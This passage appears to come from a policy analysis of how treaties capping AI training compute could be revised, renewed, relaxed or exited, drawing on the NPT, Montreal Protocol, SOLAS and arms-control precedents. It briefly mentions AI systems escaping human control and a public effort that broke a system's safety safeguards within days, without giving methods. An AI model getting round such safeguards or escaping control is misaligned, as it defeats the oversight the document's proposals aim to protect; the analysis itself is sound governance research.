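| Amendment, Chemical Weapons Convention | Majority of all parties, with no vote against | No limit | Everyone, once all who voted for it ratify |
| Adjustment, Montreal Protocol | Consensus, or two-thirds including majorities of developing and other countries | About 8 months from adoption | Everyone |
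| Tacit acceptance, SOLAS | Two-thirds in committee; fails if over a third of governments, or half the world's tonnage, object | Usually 18–24 months from adoption | Everyone except objectors |
| Technical change, Chemical Weapons Convention | Council recommendation without objections, or a conference decision | About 12 months from proposal if unopposed; 19 for the first change to the lists of chemicals | Everyone |
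| Review conference | Usually consensus | Typically every 5 years | Nobody by itself |

### Why some treaties change and others don't

Scher and colleagues point out that states have never formally amended the NPT or the Outer Space Treaty. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, have adjusted it at seven meetings and amended it at five. The protocol's original target was to halve CFC consumption. After two rounds of adjustments, the target for developed countries was to end consumption by 1996, except for agreed essential uses.

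Voting rules explain part of the difference. An amendment to the NPT needs the votes of all five recognised nuclear powers and of every party on the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-seat board, so many governments have a veto. But an easy procedure is evidently not enough to get a treaty amended. An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty takes effect, for the parties that accept it, once a simple majority has done so, yet none has ever passed. Governments have instead negotiated separate treaties on matters such as rescuing astronauts and paying for damage.

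How easily a treaty can be changed also depends on what the parties want to change. Montreal's adjustments concern amounts and dates. The NPT has hardly any numbers to adjust, and its central term is the division between countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. Any attempt to amend that division would reopen the whole bargain. The details of inspection are in separate agreements, so governments could strengthen inspections in 1997 without amending the treaty.

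The ozone negotiators also had unusual advantages after 1987. Scientific panels reported regularly, and the protocol requires the parties to base adjustments on their assessments. Companies found substitutes for CFCs and could profit from selling them. A fund helped developing countries pay for the switch. Governments may have accepted a fast procedure only because they expected to agree, in which case the procedure mattered less than it appears to have.

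SOLAS provides better evidence that procedure matters, because the amendment rule changed while the organisation and subject stayed the same and largely the same governments took part. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect under the old rule, whereas amendments under the new rule usually take effect in less than two years. Many governments had apparently never got round to accepting the earlier amendments, even though they did not oppose them.

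A better procedure therefore helps most when the obstacle is inertia. Inertia may often be the obstacle to updating technical definitions in an AI treaty, and for the many members without large AI industries. It is much less likely to be the obstacle to changing the cap. DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, but a developer that must cancel its next model may have nothing comparable to sell.

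### Revision rules in the AI drafts

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft for MIRI prioritizes speed. It combines 30-day emergency changes to the cap with a review conference every three years, and only an amendment can change its purposes or governance. The technical body can test new models trained under the cap to check whether the cap is still low enough.

The draft's amendment rule is almost the opposite of the Vienna default. An amendment takes effect without ratification as soon as the Council, initially just the United States and China, reaches consensus. All other members would have to follow rules they had no vote on. Scher and colleagues chose this for speed, but some other governments may refuse to join on those terms.

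The draft also treats inaction inconsistently. An emergency cut lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. The technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, even from the cap, and an exemption stands unless one of the powers vetoes it. If the Council is too divided or busy to act, the exemption therefore survives and the emergency cut lapses, which is the opposite of what should happen under an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence.

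*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has a more conventional structure. Its Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The head of the secretariat has the same 30-day emergency power. To keep a change in force, the Council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those voting. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough, even if the United States and China both voted against.

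The same majority could raise the cap. Exempting a single class of activity requires two-thirds, so loosening the rule for everybody would be easier than making one exception.

Amendments to the book's treaty are harder. Under Article XIV, a third of the parties must support considering a proposal, and all must accept it. If the Council recommends a proposal, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule only for technical changes, but the book's text appears to allow it for the main articles too. The treaty could therefore change before a government that needs four months to consult its parliament can respond.

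One objection would still be enough to stop an amendment. Suppose 190 countries join, and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a sensible proposal. The chance that nobody objects is then 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. With two members, it would be 98%. Governments don't decide independently, but the risk of at least one objection grows with the number of countries that can make one.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is the oldest of the three drafts. It has the most frequent reviews but the least developed procedure for changing its terms. The parties meet at least once a year to review a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti recognises that the threshold will have to fall as algorithms improve, but the draft includes no voting rule for lowering it. A future agency would adjust the threshold, and could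 lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create this agency. Until it exists, a party that disliked a new threshold could argue that the Vienna default applied and left it free to ignore the change.

### Lowering a cap after an algorithmic advance

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors find that a new method needs a third of the computation to train an equally capable model. The parties have to lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to restore the original margin of safety. Other improvements continue at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite, so the new cap may be out of date by the time it applies.

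With a Montreal-style adjustment, a proposal must circulate for six months before the meeting that decides on it. If the parties meet once a year and the discovery comes just too late for the next meeting, they must wait about 18 months to decide. The London and Vienna adjustments took effect eight months after the decision, and at that pace the whole process takes between 14 and 26 months.

An amendment made by tacit acceptance, as under SOLAS, would take six months to circulate and then usually another 18 to 24 months. An ordinary amendment would probably take at least two years, and the IMO's experience suggests it could take more than ten or never happen.

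| Procedure | Time from proposal to new cap | Further fall in computation needed in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order, MIRI or book draft | Days, but the order lasts only 30 days | Very little |
| Technical change, Chemical Weapons Convention model | About 12 months if unopposed | 3-fold |
| Adjustment, Montreal model | 14–26 months | 4- to 11-fold |
| Tacit acceptance, SOLAS model | 24–30 months | 9- to 16-fold |
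| Ordinary amendment | 2 years at best | 9-fold or more |

These estimates leave out the time each country needs to change its own laws. They also assume that the parties propose a single new number. The parties could instead adopt a series of future cuts, as the ozone negotiators did. This would make a slow procedure less harmful but would not help with a sudden advance.

Under MIRI's procedure, the head of the technical body could lower the cap the same day inspectors reported the method. Inspectors at large data centres could then refuse to approve new training runs above the new cap. The draft doesn't specify what happens to runs already under way, though the technical body can pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

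The chip limit would need to change as well. The 16 unmonitored H100 chips that the draft allows would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about eight months to reach the new cap. To bring that time back to two years, the limit would have to fall to five chips. The emergency power also covers the chip limit, but the draft originally gives countries 120 days to move larger clusters to declared sites. An order that lapses after 30 days would expire before most owners had moved anything.

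The United States and China must both approve the new cap within those 30 days. China might withhold approval if, for example, an American company invented the method and China suspected that Washington wanted to slow Chinese developers who were about to copy it. The cap would then return to 10²⁴. The draft doesn't prohibit the technical body from issuing the same order again, but each power can veto the body's decisions, and it is unclear whether a veto could end an emergency order early. If it could, the order would be certain to last 30 days only if neither power objected.

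The non-urgent route has no deadline either. The technical body proposes a change, and either power can veto it. One to three months seems a reasonable estimate if both governments want their own experts to check the finding, but the text would allow them to take years.

### Consent and delegated power

Fast procedures require states to agree in advance to obey rules they may vote against. Developing countries accepted this in the ozone treaty partly because decisions needed separate majorities of developing and developed countries, which protected them as a group. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. But if the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

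Weighting votes by computing power, much as SOLAS weights objections by tonnage, would favour the leading country. If it had more than half of the world's AI computing power, it could block any change alone, while its main rival could not. The rival would seem to have little reason to sign such a treaty, so both powers would probably need a veto over changes to the cap itself.

A change can also bind a country internationally but have little force in its domestic law. In 2006 an American appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. The case suggests that an AI treaty's emergency orders would need support from domestic legislation, although the decisions at issue were not adjustments. Congress could authorise regulators in advance to apply any new cap within a stated range.

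A veto protects a government from unwanted rules, but it can also favour either looser or stricter limits. A fixed cap becomes looser each year as algorithms improve, so a government that wants more powerful AI can get it by blocking every revision. If the cap instead fell automatically each year, a deadlock would favour the government that wants stricter limits. What happens when governments can't agree may matter more than the voting rule.

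Technical experts are the obvious people to hold emergency powers because they can act in a day and would see the evidence first, but both governments would have to trust them. In the MIRI draft, the Council appoints the head of the technical body by consensus and can dismiss them the same way, so neither government can appoint or remove anyone alone. This protects the office from pressure, but a disagreement could leave it empty. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. A treaty could avoid this by letting the current head stay until both governments accepted a successor.

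The experts' power should also have limits. For example, they might be allowed to cut the cap by up to a factor of three for six months, but not to raise it. The cut would stand unless both powers voted to end it. A mistaken cut would delay developers by some months, whereas a cut that lapsed too early could let someone train and release a model that nobody could recall. Governments would probably insist on a shorter period if they expected many false alarms.

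Changes that would defeat the agreement's purpose need a different rule, and labeling them technical should not exempt them from it. Raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP would change only a number, but it would allow models far larger than those the treaty was meant to prevent. Older treaties exclude some terms from their fast amendment procedures. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes its rules on challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice, and SOLAS excludes its main articles.

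An AI treaty could protect its aim, inspection rights and voting rules in the same way, and require an amendment for any increase in the cap beyond a set amount. It should also guard against the United States and China agreeing to loosen the limits, because the MIRI draft would let them jointly lift the cap while every other member objected. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The consensus rule works if the two governments distrust each other, but not if both decide that the limits have become too burdensome. Requiring two-thirds of the other members to approve any loosening would give the rest of the world some protection without slowing cuts to the cap.

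## Ending, renewing or relaxing limits on AI development

Even a cap that the parties can revise needs rules for how it ends. Negotiators can set an expiry date, let states withdraw, or name the evidence that would justify loosening the limit. Many governments would refuse to sign a permanent cap on AI today, but a cap that is too easy to end may achieve very little.

### Why states sign for a limited time

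Most international agreements have an end date. In a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, signed between 1925 and 2004, more than half had a limited term (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). In an earlier, smaller sample, the share ranged from 44% of human rights agreements to nearly 80% of economic ones (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*).

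*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) explains limited terms by uncertainty. In its model, states choose a limited term more often when they are unsure what an agreement will bring them and when they dislike risk, and less often when a limited term is burdensome. The data support all three predictions. To keep the test fair, one team judged the problems states had faced and a separate team recorded the terms those states chose. An agreement counted as highly uncertain if shocks could substantially change who gained from it, or if nobody knew how it would work in practice. A cap on AI training would meet both conditions.

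The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, raised the price of coffee by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but several African countries were expanding production quickly and expected to deserve larger shares later. A permanent division would probably have been impossible to negotiate. Because the term was limited, every country had an interest in keeping to the quotas until the next negotiation, and the parties changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. Koremenos also thinks that the United States, which joined to support Latin American economies during the Cold War, would probably have refused a permanent commitment.

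A time limit can therefore make a promise more credible. A government stuck with bad terms forever has a strong reason to cheat, whereas one that can renegotiate in five years may prefer to wait. Time limits may also speed up negotiations. In a random sample of agreements studied in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), those without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate, perhaps because states fight harder over terms that will bind them indefinitely.

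This research mostly shows what states choose, which is weaker evidence about what they should choose for AI. When a coffee agreement expires, traders return to an ordinary market, and the next agreement can correct most mistakes. But if a cap on AI expires too early, someone might train a system that nobody can withdraw.

*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that, in the same sample of 234 agreements, 70% let a party withdraw and 19% let it temporarily suspend its obligations. Only 13 agreements had neither provision and no limited term, so an AI treaty without any of the three would be very unusual.

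In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied withdrawal in a sample of 142 agreements. Nearly all the human rights agreements had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. According to Helfer's summary of their findings in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, most clauses required 12 or six months' notice, and notice periods tended to be longer where the parties had more to gain by cheating. AI developers would have much to gain by breaking a cap, so this pattern suggests a long notice period.

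### Duration and exit in five arms control treaties

| Treaty | Term | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, after which the treaty ended for everyone | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years from 1970, then a decision on extension | Three months | Indefinite extension in 1995; North Korea announced its exit in 1993 and 2003 |
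| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| START I (1991) | 15 years from 1994, renewable for five years at a time | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years from 2011, with one extension of up to five years | Three months | Extended in February 2021; expired in February 2026 |

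The Washington treaty limited the size and number of battleships in the five largest navies. None of the five could leave before the end of 1936, although a country at war could suspend some of its obligations. Japan's notice of withdrawal ended the limits for all five. It also obliged them to hold a conference within a year, but Japan walked out because the others would not let it have as large a navy as theirs.

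The NPT required its parties to hold a conference after 25 years to extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference did not have the option of ending the treaty, so the 25 years were not a normal expiry date. This was a compromise between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had wanted an unlimited treaty, and countries such as West Germany and Italy, which did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for ever before they had seen how the treaty worked. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote and adopted a set of political promises, including one to finish a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. The countries without nuclear weapons got these promises in return for their agreement, but gave up the bargaining power that another deadline would have given them.

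START I expired before Washington and Moscow finished negotiating its replacement, although they could have extended it for five years. The replacement, New START, took effect 14 months later. Both governments said they would act in the spirit of the old treaty in the meantime, but inspectors no longer had the right to visit missile bases. New START came within two days of expiring in 2021 before the two governments extended it. The treaty allowed only one extension, so keeping the limits after that would require a new treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

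Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Helfer points out that the departing state generally decides for itself whether it has met this test. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, President Bush cited the need for defences against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. Russia called the decision a mistake, and the day after the withdrawal took effect, it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, another nuclear arms treaty.

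North Korea exploited the notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the announcement in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that it had only one day of notice left. The other parties have never agreed on whether it legally left. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty should at least specify that a state that cancels its notice must serve the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

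### Finke's test for relaxation conditions

These treaties set out what happens when a state wants to leave early. But none of the agreements Finke surveys, which also include treaties on climate and the ozone layer, specifies what evidence would show that its purpose had been achieved and its limits could end. Finke's paper tries to specify such evidence for AI.

It assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computation used in training, while a few countries outside the agreement keep a small but real ability to develop frontier AI. Members can't switch off each other's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect large economic benefits from AI.

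Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing limits by four criteria, given here in Finke's order of importance. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try to meet it without making AI safer or opponents try to stop anyone from meeting it. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps to act on its own judgement. Verifiability is whether all the parties can tell that someone has met the condition. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

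| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
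| Conditions specified later | – | High | – | Medium |

Without a condition for ending it, the cap would last until every party agreed to lift it. Universal consent is some evidence that the danger has passed, but a single state could keep the cap in place long afterwards. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the date is unrelated to the danger. Allowing states to withdraw after extraordinary events protects their sovereignty, but a withdrawal would be almost no evidence of safety.

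Finke rates the absence of incidents too highly as a test. AI could cause little harm under a cap because the cap is working, so a lack of incidents would not show what would happen without it. Finke makes this objection but still rates the test's accuracy as medium. The high score for verifiability is also doubtful, because it is often unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Of the 370 incidents in 2025 that Finke cites from one database, 211 were the work of malicious actors. A country that wanted to keep the cap could also arrange incidents itself.

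The creation of a global AI project would be an easy condition to verify, and the project would give its members less reason to race each other. But the project would still need rules on when to build more powerful systems, so this condition mostly leaves that decision to its members. If the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, for example by withstanding cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The parties could ask a council of experts whether ending the cap would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. But governments might weigh the dangers differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and would hesitate to hand them the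 decision.

Instead, the council could judge specific technical achievements. Finke describes three candidates: mathematical proof that an AI system meets its safety requirements, resistance to people who try to make it produce harmful output, and a complete explanation of its outputs that humans can understand. Many developers consider such proof unattainable. In one trial of resistance, people spent 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards without anyone obtaining harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first trial as proof of safety would have relaxed its cap too soon.

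Finke does not add up the scores. If high, medium and low count as 3, 2 and 1, and the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness comes first with 23 points out of 30, while the absence of incidents gets 21 and a fixed time limit 19. With equal weights, the fixed time limit comes first. The case for preparedness therefore depends on giving more weight to accuracy than to whether states have used such a condition before. That seems right for a danger without close precedents.

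### Restricting first and deciding later how to stop

Nobody can yet write a good preparedness condition, so Finke would have the parties leave it for later. Governments similarly signed the Vienna Convention on ozone before they knew which limits to adopt. Because AI development is much faster than ozone depletion was, Finke would instead apply the cap from the start and have the parties postpone only the conditions for relaxing it. They would also learn how safety research progresses under a cap, which they could not observe beforehand.

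The agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI systems that escape human control. The parties would have to accept the conditions, because Finke expects an organisation acting alone to set them too loosely or too strictly for some members. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

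If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a cap left unchanged for five years would end up about 240 times too loose. The organisation would therefore have to keep lowering the cap while it worked out when to raise it.

### If the parties cannot agree at the deadline

Finke's plan leaves unclear what happens if the parties can agree neither on conditions nor on an extension. Since the agreement is supposed to end after five years, the cap would presumably lapse. Delay would therefore suit a government that wants to keep the cap at first, because the cap stays in force during the talks, but as the deadline approaches it would favor a government that wants to build more powerful AI, which would only have to refuse every proposal and wait.

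Suppose each of two powers has a 60% chance of wanting to keep the cap at the deadline, and each decides independently. If the cap lapses unless both agree to extend it, it survives 36% of the time. If it continues unless both agree to end it, it survives 84% of the time. In both cases, the powers want the same things and each has a veto.

Whether a cap should lapse or continue by default depends mainly on which mistake would be worse. Keeping a cap for two unnecessary years would deprive people of some of AI's benefits, possibly including medical treatments that would then come too late for some patients. Ending it too early could cause permanent harm. If ending it too early were 20 times as bad, a lapse would be the better default only when the chance that uncapped AI was still dangerous was below about 5%. When governments disagree about the danger, few people could be that confident that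 it had passed.

However, a government is less likely to sign a cap that it may never be able to end, or it might sign and then cheat. One compromise would be to keep the cap unchanged for two more years after a failed negotiation. Those who wanted to build would still gain something each year from better algorithms, without the sudden change of a complete lapse. After the two years, the parties could let a wider group decide by majority. Finke suggests a similar rule, under which the agreement of a designated subset of members would be enough to move to the next phase. This helps only if the subset does not consist of the two governments that disagree.

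The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how much a default can matter. The United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any country in the deal could report a serious breach by Iran. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto, which normally blocks sanctions, could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could use the same method to restore an earlier cap if relaxing it had gone badly, provided nobody had already released a dangerous model.

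A default also matters only if withdrawing from the agreement is harder than waiting for a limit to end. If a cap continued indefinitely by default but the United States and China could each withdraw on four months' notice, a country that wanted to build beyond the cap would withdraw. That would effectively end an agreement that depends on both countries.

### Preparing for the last day

When a limit has a known expiry date, everyone can prepare for its end. Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to end could spend its final years preparing to expand, and that companies would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. For example, the Japanese navy began designing the battleship Yamato in 1934, before Japan gave notice to terminate the Washington treaty. Less than a year after the limits ended, it started building the ship, which was nearly twice the size the treaty had permitted.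 The design work did not violate the treaty, which restricted only what countries built or acquired.

While a cap on training compute is in force, AI companies could openly prepare for its end by buying chips to run existing models and later using those chips for training. At the recent rate of growth, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter would be about 100 times as large after five years. If the largest training runs grew by the same factor once a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP expired, they could soon reach 10²⁷ FLOP, before safety researchers had any chance to study models trained with amounts of compute in between.

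The parties could avoid this jump by raising the cap in steps, as Finke envisions for relaxation in general. If they tripled it every six months, it would pass 10²⁷ at the fifth increase, two years after the first. Testers could examine the new models after each step, and the parties could stop raising the cap if the testers found something alarming. Limiting the stock of chips would work better still, but it would also restrict the ordinary use of AI, which most drafts try to protect. Moving large clusters to monitored sites, as the MIRI draft requires, would let inspectors see the stockpile grow but would not reduce it.

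A longer warning before limits expire would also have mixed effects. START I required its parties to meet at least a year before it expired to consider an extension, which made sense for missiles that took years to build. With AI, an early decision against renewal would give governments time to strengthen their defences, but also give developers time to order chips.

### Two opposite ways to handle withdrawal

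Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues also worry about outsiders catching up. They think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to reach today's frontier, well within Finke's five years.

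The four-month notice period is based on the time it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines an outsider that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. A member must be free to exceed the cap by the time the outsider is ready, so the notice period should be no longer than construction takes. According to data from Epoch AI that Finke consulted in April 2026, the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, but developers had already completed one frontier facility in about four. Finke chose the shorter time. Four months is in the shortest third of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau recorded.

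The logic is sound for a loose cap, but four months is at best an upper limit. The record construction time can only fall as companies build more data centres. The calculation also assumes that the member notices the outsider immediately. If an outsider built at record speed and the member took two months to find out, the outsider would have a working data centre two months before the notice ran out. But most builders will be much slower than the record, and a member that saw the chips arrive would have more warning.

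Construction time hardly matters if the cap is tight. Finke assumes a cap so high that a run needs roughly the computing power that a large American data centre now contributes to training a frontier model. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 H100 chips, which would fit in a shipping container, could reach the limit in about four months. An outsider would not have to build anything, so no reasonable notice period would let a member stay ahead by withdrawing.

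A short notice period also gives members less protection from each other. The clause that lets the United States respond to an outsider would also let the United States or China leave to race the other. The remaining members would have only four months to prepare, while the departing state could have been planning for years. A treaty could require 12 months' notice in general and allow four months only when inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to exceeding the cap. That would fit the finding that states want longer notice where the temptation to cheat is greater.

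The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the opposite approach. Its exit terms, in *Article XV*, resemble those of the MIRI draft. The treaty has no end date, and a state must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. It must also give up or disable its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the members may still take protective action against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

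A state that left the treaty would therefore still be bound by the ban. This makes sense if superintelligence would endanger everyone, since leaving the treaty would not make a country's AI any safer for the rest of the world. Some other treaties also bind states after they leave. Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years. But protecting foreign investments demands much less of a state than giving up an industry.

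Helfer also notes that making any treaty hard to leave can lead governments to refuse to join or, if compliance becomes too burdensome, to stay in and break the rules. A state that wanted to build superintelligence would have no reason to give notice under this treaty, because notice would start the removal of its chips. It would do better to cheat in secret, so the strict exit terms depend on inspections that can detect cheating. Finke's lenient terms would at least encourage a dissatisfied government to announce its plans, though the other members could do little about them.

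### Pleading changed circumstances

If a treaty capping AI development had no exit clause, the Vienna Convention's default rule would probably prevent countries from withdrawing. When lawyers drafted that rule in the 1960s, one proposal listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely if they had no exit clause. The final version replaced the list with a vaguer test based on the parties' intentions and the treaty's nature. If that test allows withdrawal, the default notice period is 12 months.

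A state could still plead a fundamental change of circumstances. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that legal scholars disagree about how far this doctrine applies in practice. Courts have read it narrowly. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part, arguing that communism had ended, the project had become less profitable, and people knew more about the environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the plea. It held that the changes had not radically transformed what Hungary still had to do, that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had provisions to accommodate change.

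A government trying to escape an AI cap would have an even harder case. Everyone who signs such a treaty expects AI to change quickly, and the more carefully negotiators provide for revision, the harder it is for anyone to claim surprise. Even Finke's example, an outsider that might overtake the members, would probably not justify leaving. The members would have foreseen this danger, since it is the reason for Finke's withdrawal clause, and the cap would still require what it did before, even if compliance had become more burdensome. If negotiators want an outsider's progress to release the members from a cap, they should write that into the treaty, preferably as a reason for all members to raise the cap together rather than for one to leave.

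## Whether postponed agreements are reached

Governments that postpone a treaty's permanent terms are relying on being able to agree on them later. In the earlier worked example, signing a treaty that the parties could revise in half of cases was better than waiting if the chance of no later agreement exceeded about 17%. Nobody can measure that chance for AI, but the diplomacy of 2026 provides some evidence about it.

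### The case that nobody will sign in advance

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that states are very unlikely to agree on serious rules before powerful AI arrives. He thinks the many researchers looking for a design clever enough to satisfy every government won't find one, because no major power wants an agreement that the others could accept.

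The United States builds most frontier models, so it could mostly use its own laws to change how companies develop them. Forethought's Intelsat model depends on the United States making concessions to allies for the sake of a larger goal, but Leicht thinks American foreign policy no longer works that way. A Chinese proposal would fail without American support, since any country that joined would risk losing access to American chips and models. Verification would require both powers to reveal secrets about their most valuable systems. Researchers have made verification more technically feasible, but that doesn't make either government willing to accept it. Middle powers have little leverage over the two countries they would most like to restrain, and usually know less about AI.

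Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers of access to American chips, Leicht expected countries such as India to fight hard for a better tier. They did not, which Leicht takes as a sign that their diplomats had barely noticed what was at stake. As governments notice the stakes, their priorities change, and a negotiation that takes years may have to start again. This nearly happened to the EU's AI Act. Specialists began it as a technical law about consumer markets, but ministers and heads of government took over once AI became a political issue, and they had little reason to respect the specialists' compromises.

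Leicht would therefore prepare for agreements that respond to events. Governments might act together after terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, or when an arms race became too expensive, as the naval race had by the time of the Washington treaty. Leaders would probably negotiate in a hurry and cover only the immediate problem. Leicht's best example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, because it dealt with one danger from one country and even China and Russia supported it. Leicht treats the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because its negotiators also worked under great political pressure and sidelined their experts.

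If Leicht is right, both sides of the debate about deferral have a problem. Those who want to fix terms early have nobody to sign with, while those who would wait can expect only narrow agreements, and none on many issues. A government that postponed the choice between a non-proliferation club and verified limits might find that later talks were about something much smaller, such as access to one kind of biological software.

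Leicht wrote before the events of 2026, and the point about American self-sufficiency now looks weaker. American law can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model that is good at hacking. But a shared danger does not necessarily lead to a treaty. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

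### Crises as an opening

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report published in March by the British policy institute Chatham House. They blame the deadlock partly on rivalry and partly on the weakness of governments compared with AI companies. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, it promised £100 million over two years, which they think is less than the major labs spend in a week. They expect rapid progress only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets.

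They think a crisis leads to lasting rules only if leaders present it as a shared danger, someone with accepted authority can act quickly, institutions that can carry out the decisions already exist, and governments have reasons to keep the rules after public attention moves on.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions fairly well. It hit all the major economies at once, and existing central banks and finance ministries led the response. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board from an existing forum and agreed on stricter capital standards for banks, known as Basel III. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis hurt them too.

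In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its defences against cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act or a procedure ready. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization was there to coordinate officials, but most governments still acted on their own.

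These cases are better evidence for preparing than for waiting. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, far more than the other two crises, but produced the least coordinated response, so a bigger shock doesn't reliably bring more cooperation. Bank regulation was also easier to agree on than an AI cap would be. Basel III is a set of standards that countries write into their own law, not a treaty, and few governments could hope to gain from a banking collapse in a rival country.

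The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention more briefly, shows how much preparation can matter. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying each other of accidents and one on emergency help. The drafters could start from guidelines on both subjects that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

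The Chatham House recommendations would give AI negotiators a similar start. Experts would write treaty texts in advance so that governments could adopt them within days. The texts would be modular, so a government could accept one part and refuse another. They would also include red lines, meaning risks that governments had already agreed were unacceptable. AI safety institutes would get formal powers to respond to a crisis, under conditions that each country defined beforehand. Engineers would build ways to shut down or repair a dangerous model quickly.

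### What could go wrong with waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they warn that one without preparation would probably produce bad rules. A stronger objection from those who want limits now is that the first crisis big enough to change governments' minds may also be too big to recover from. If a released model helped someone start a pandemic, governments could agree to ban such models but not recall the copies. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United Nations' scientific panel raised a related problem in its first report in July, warning that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

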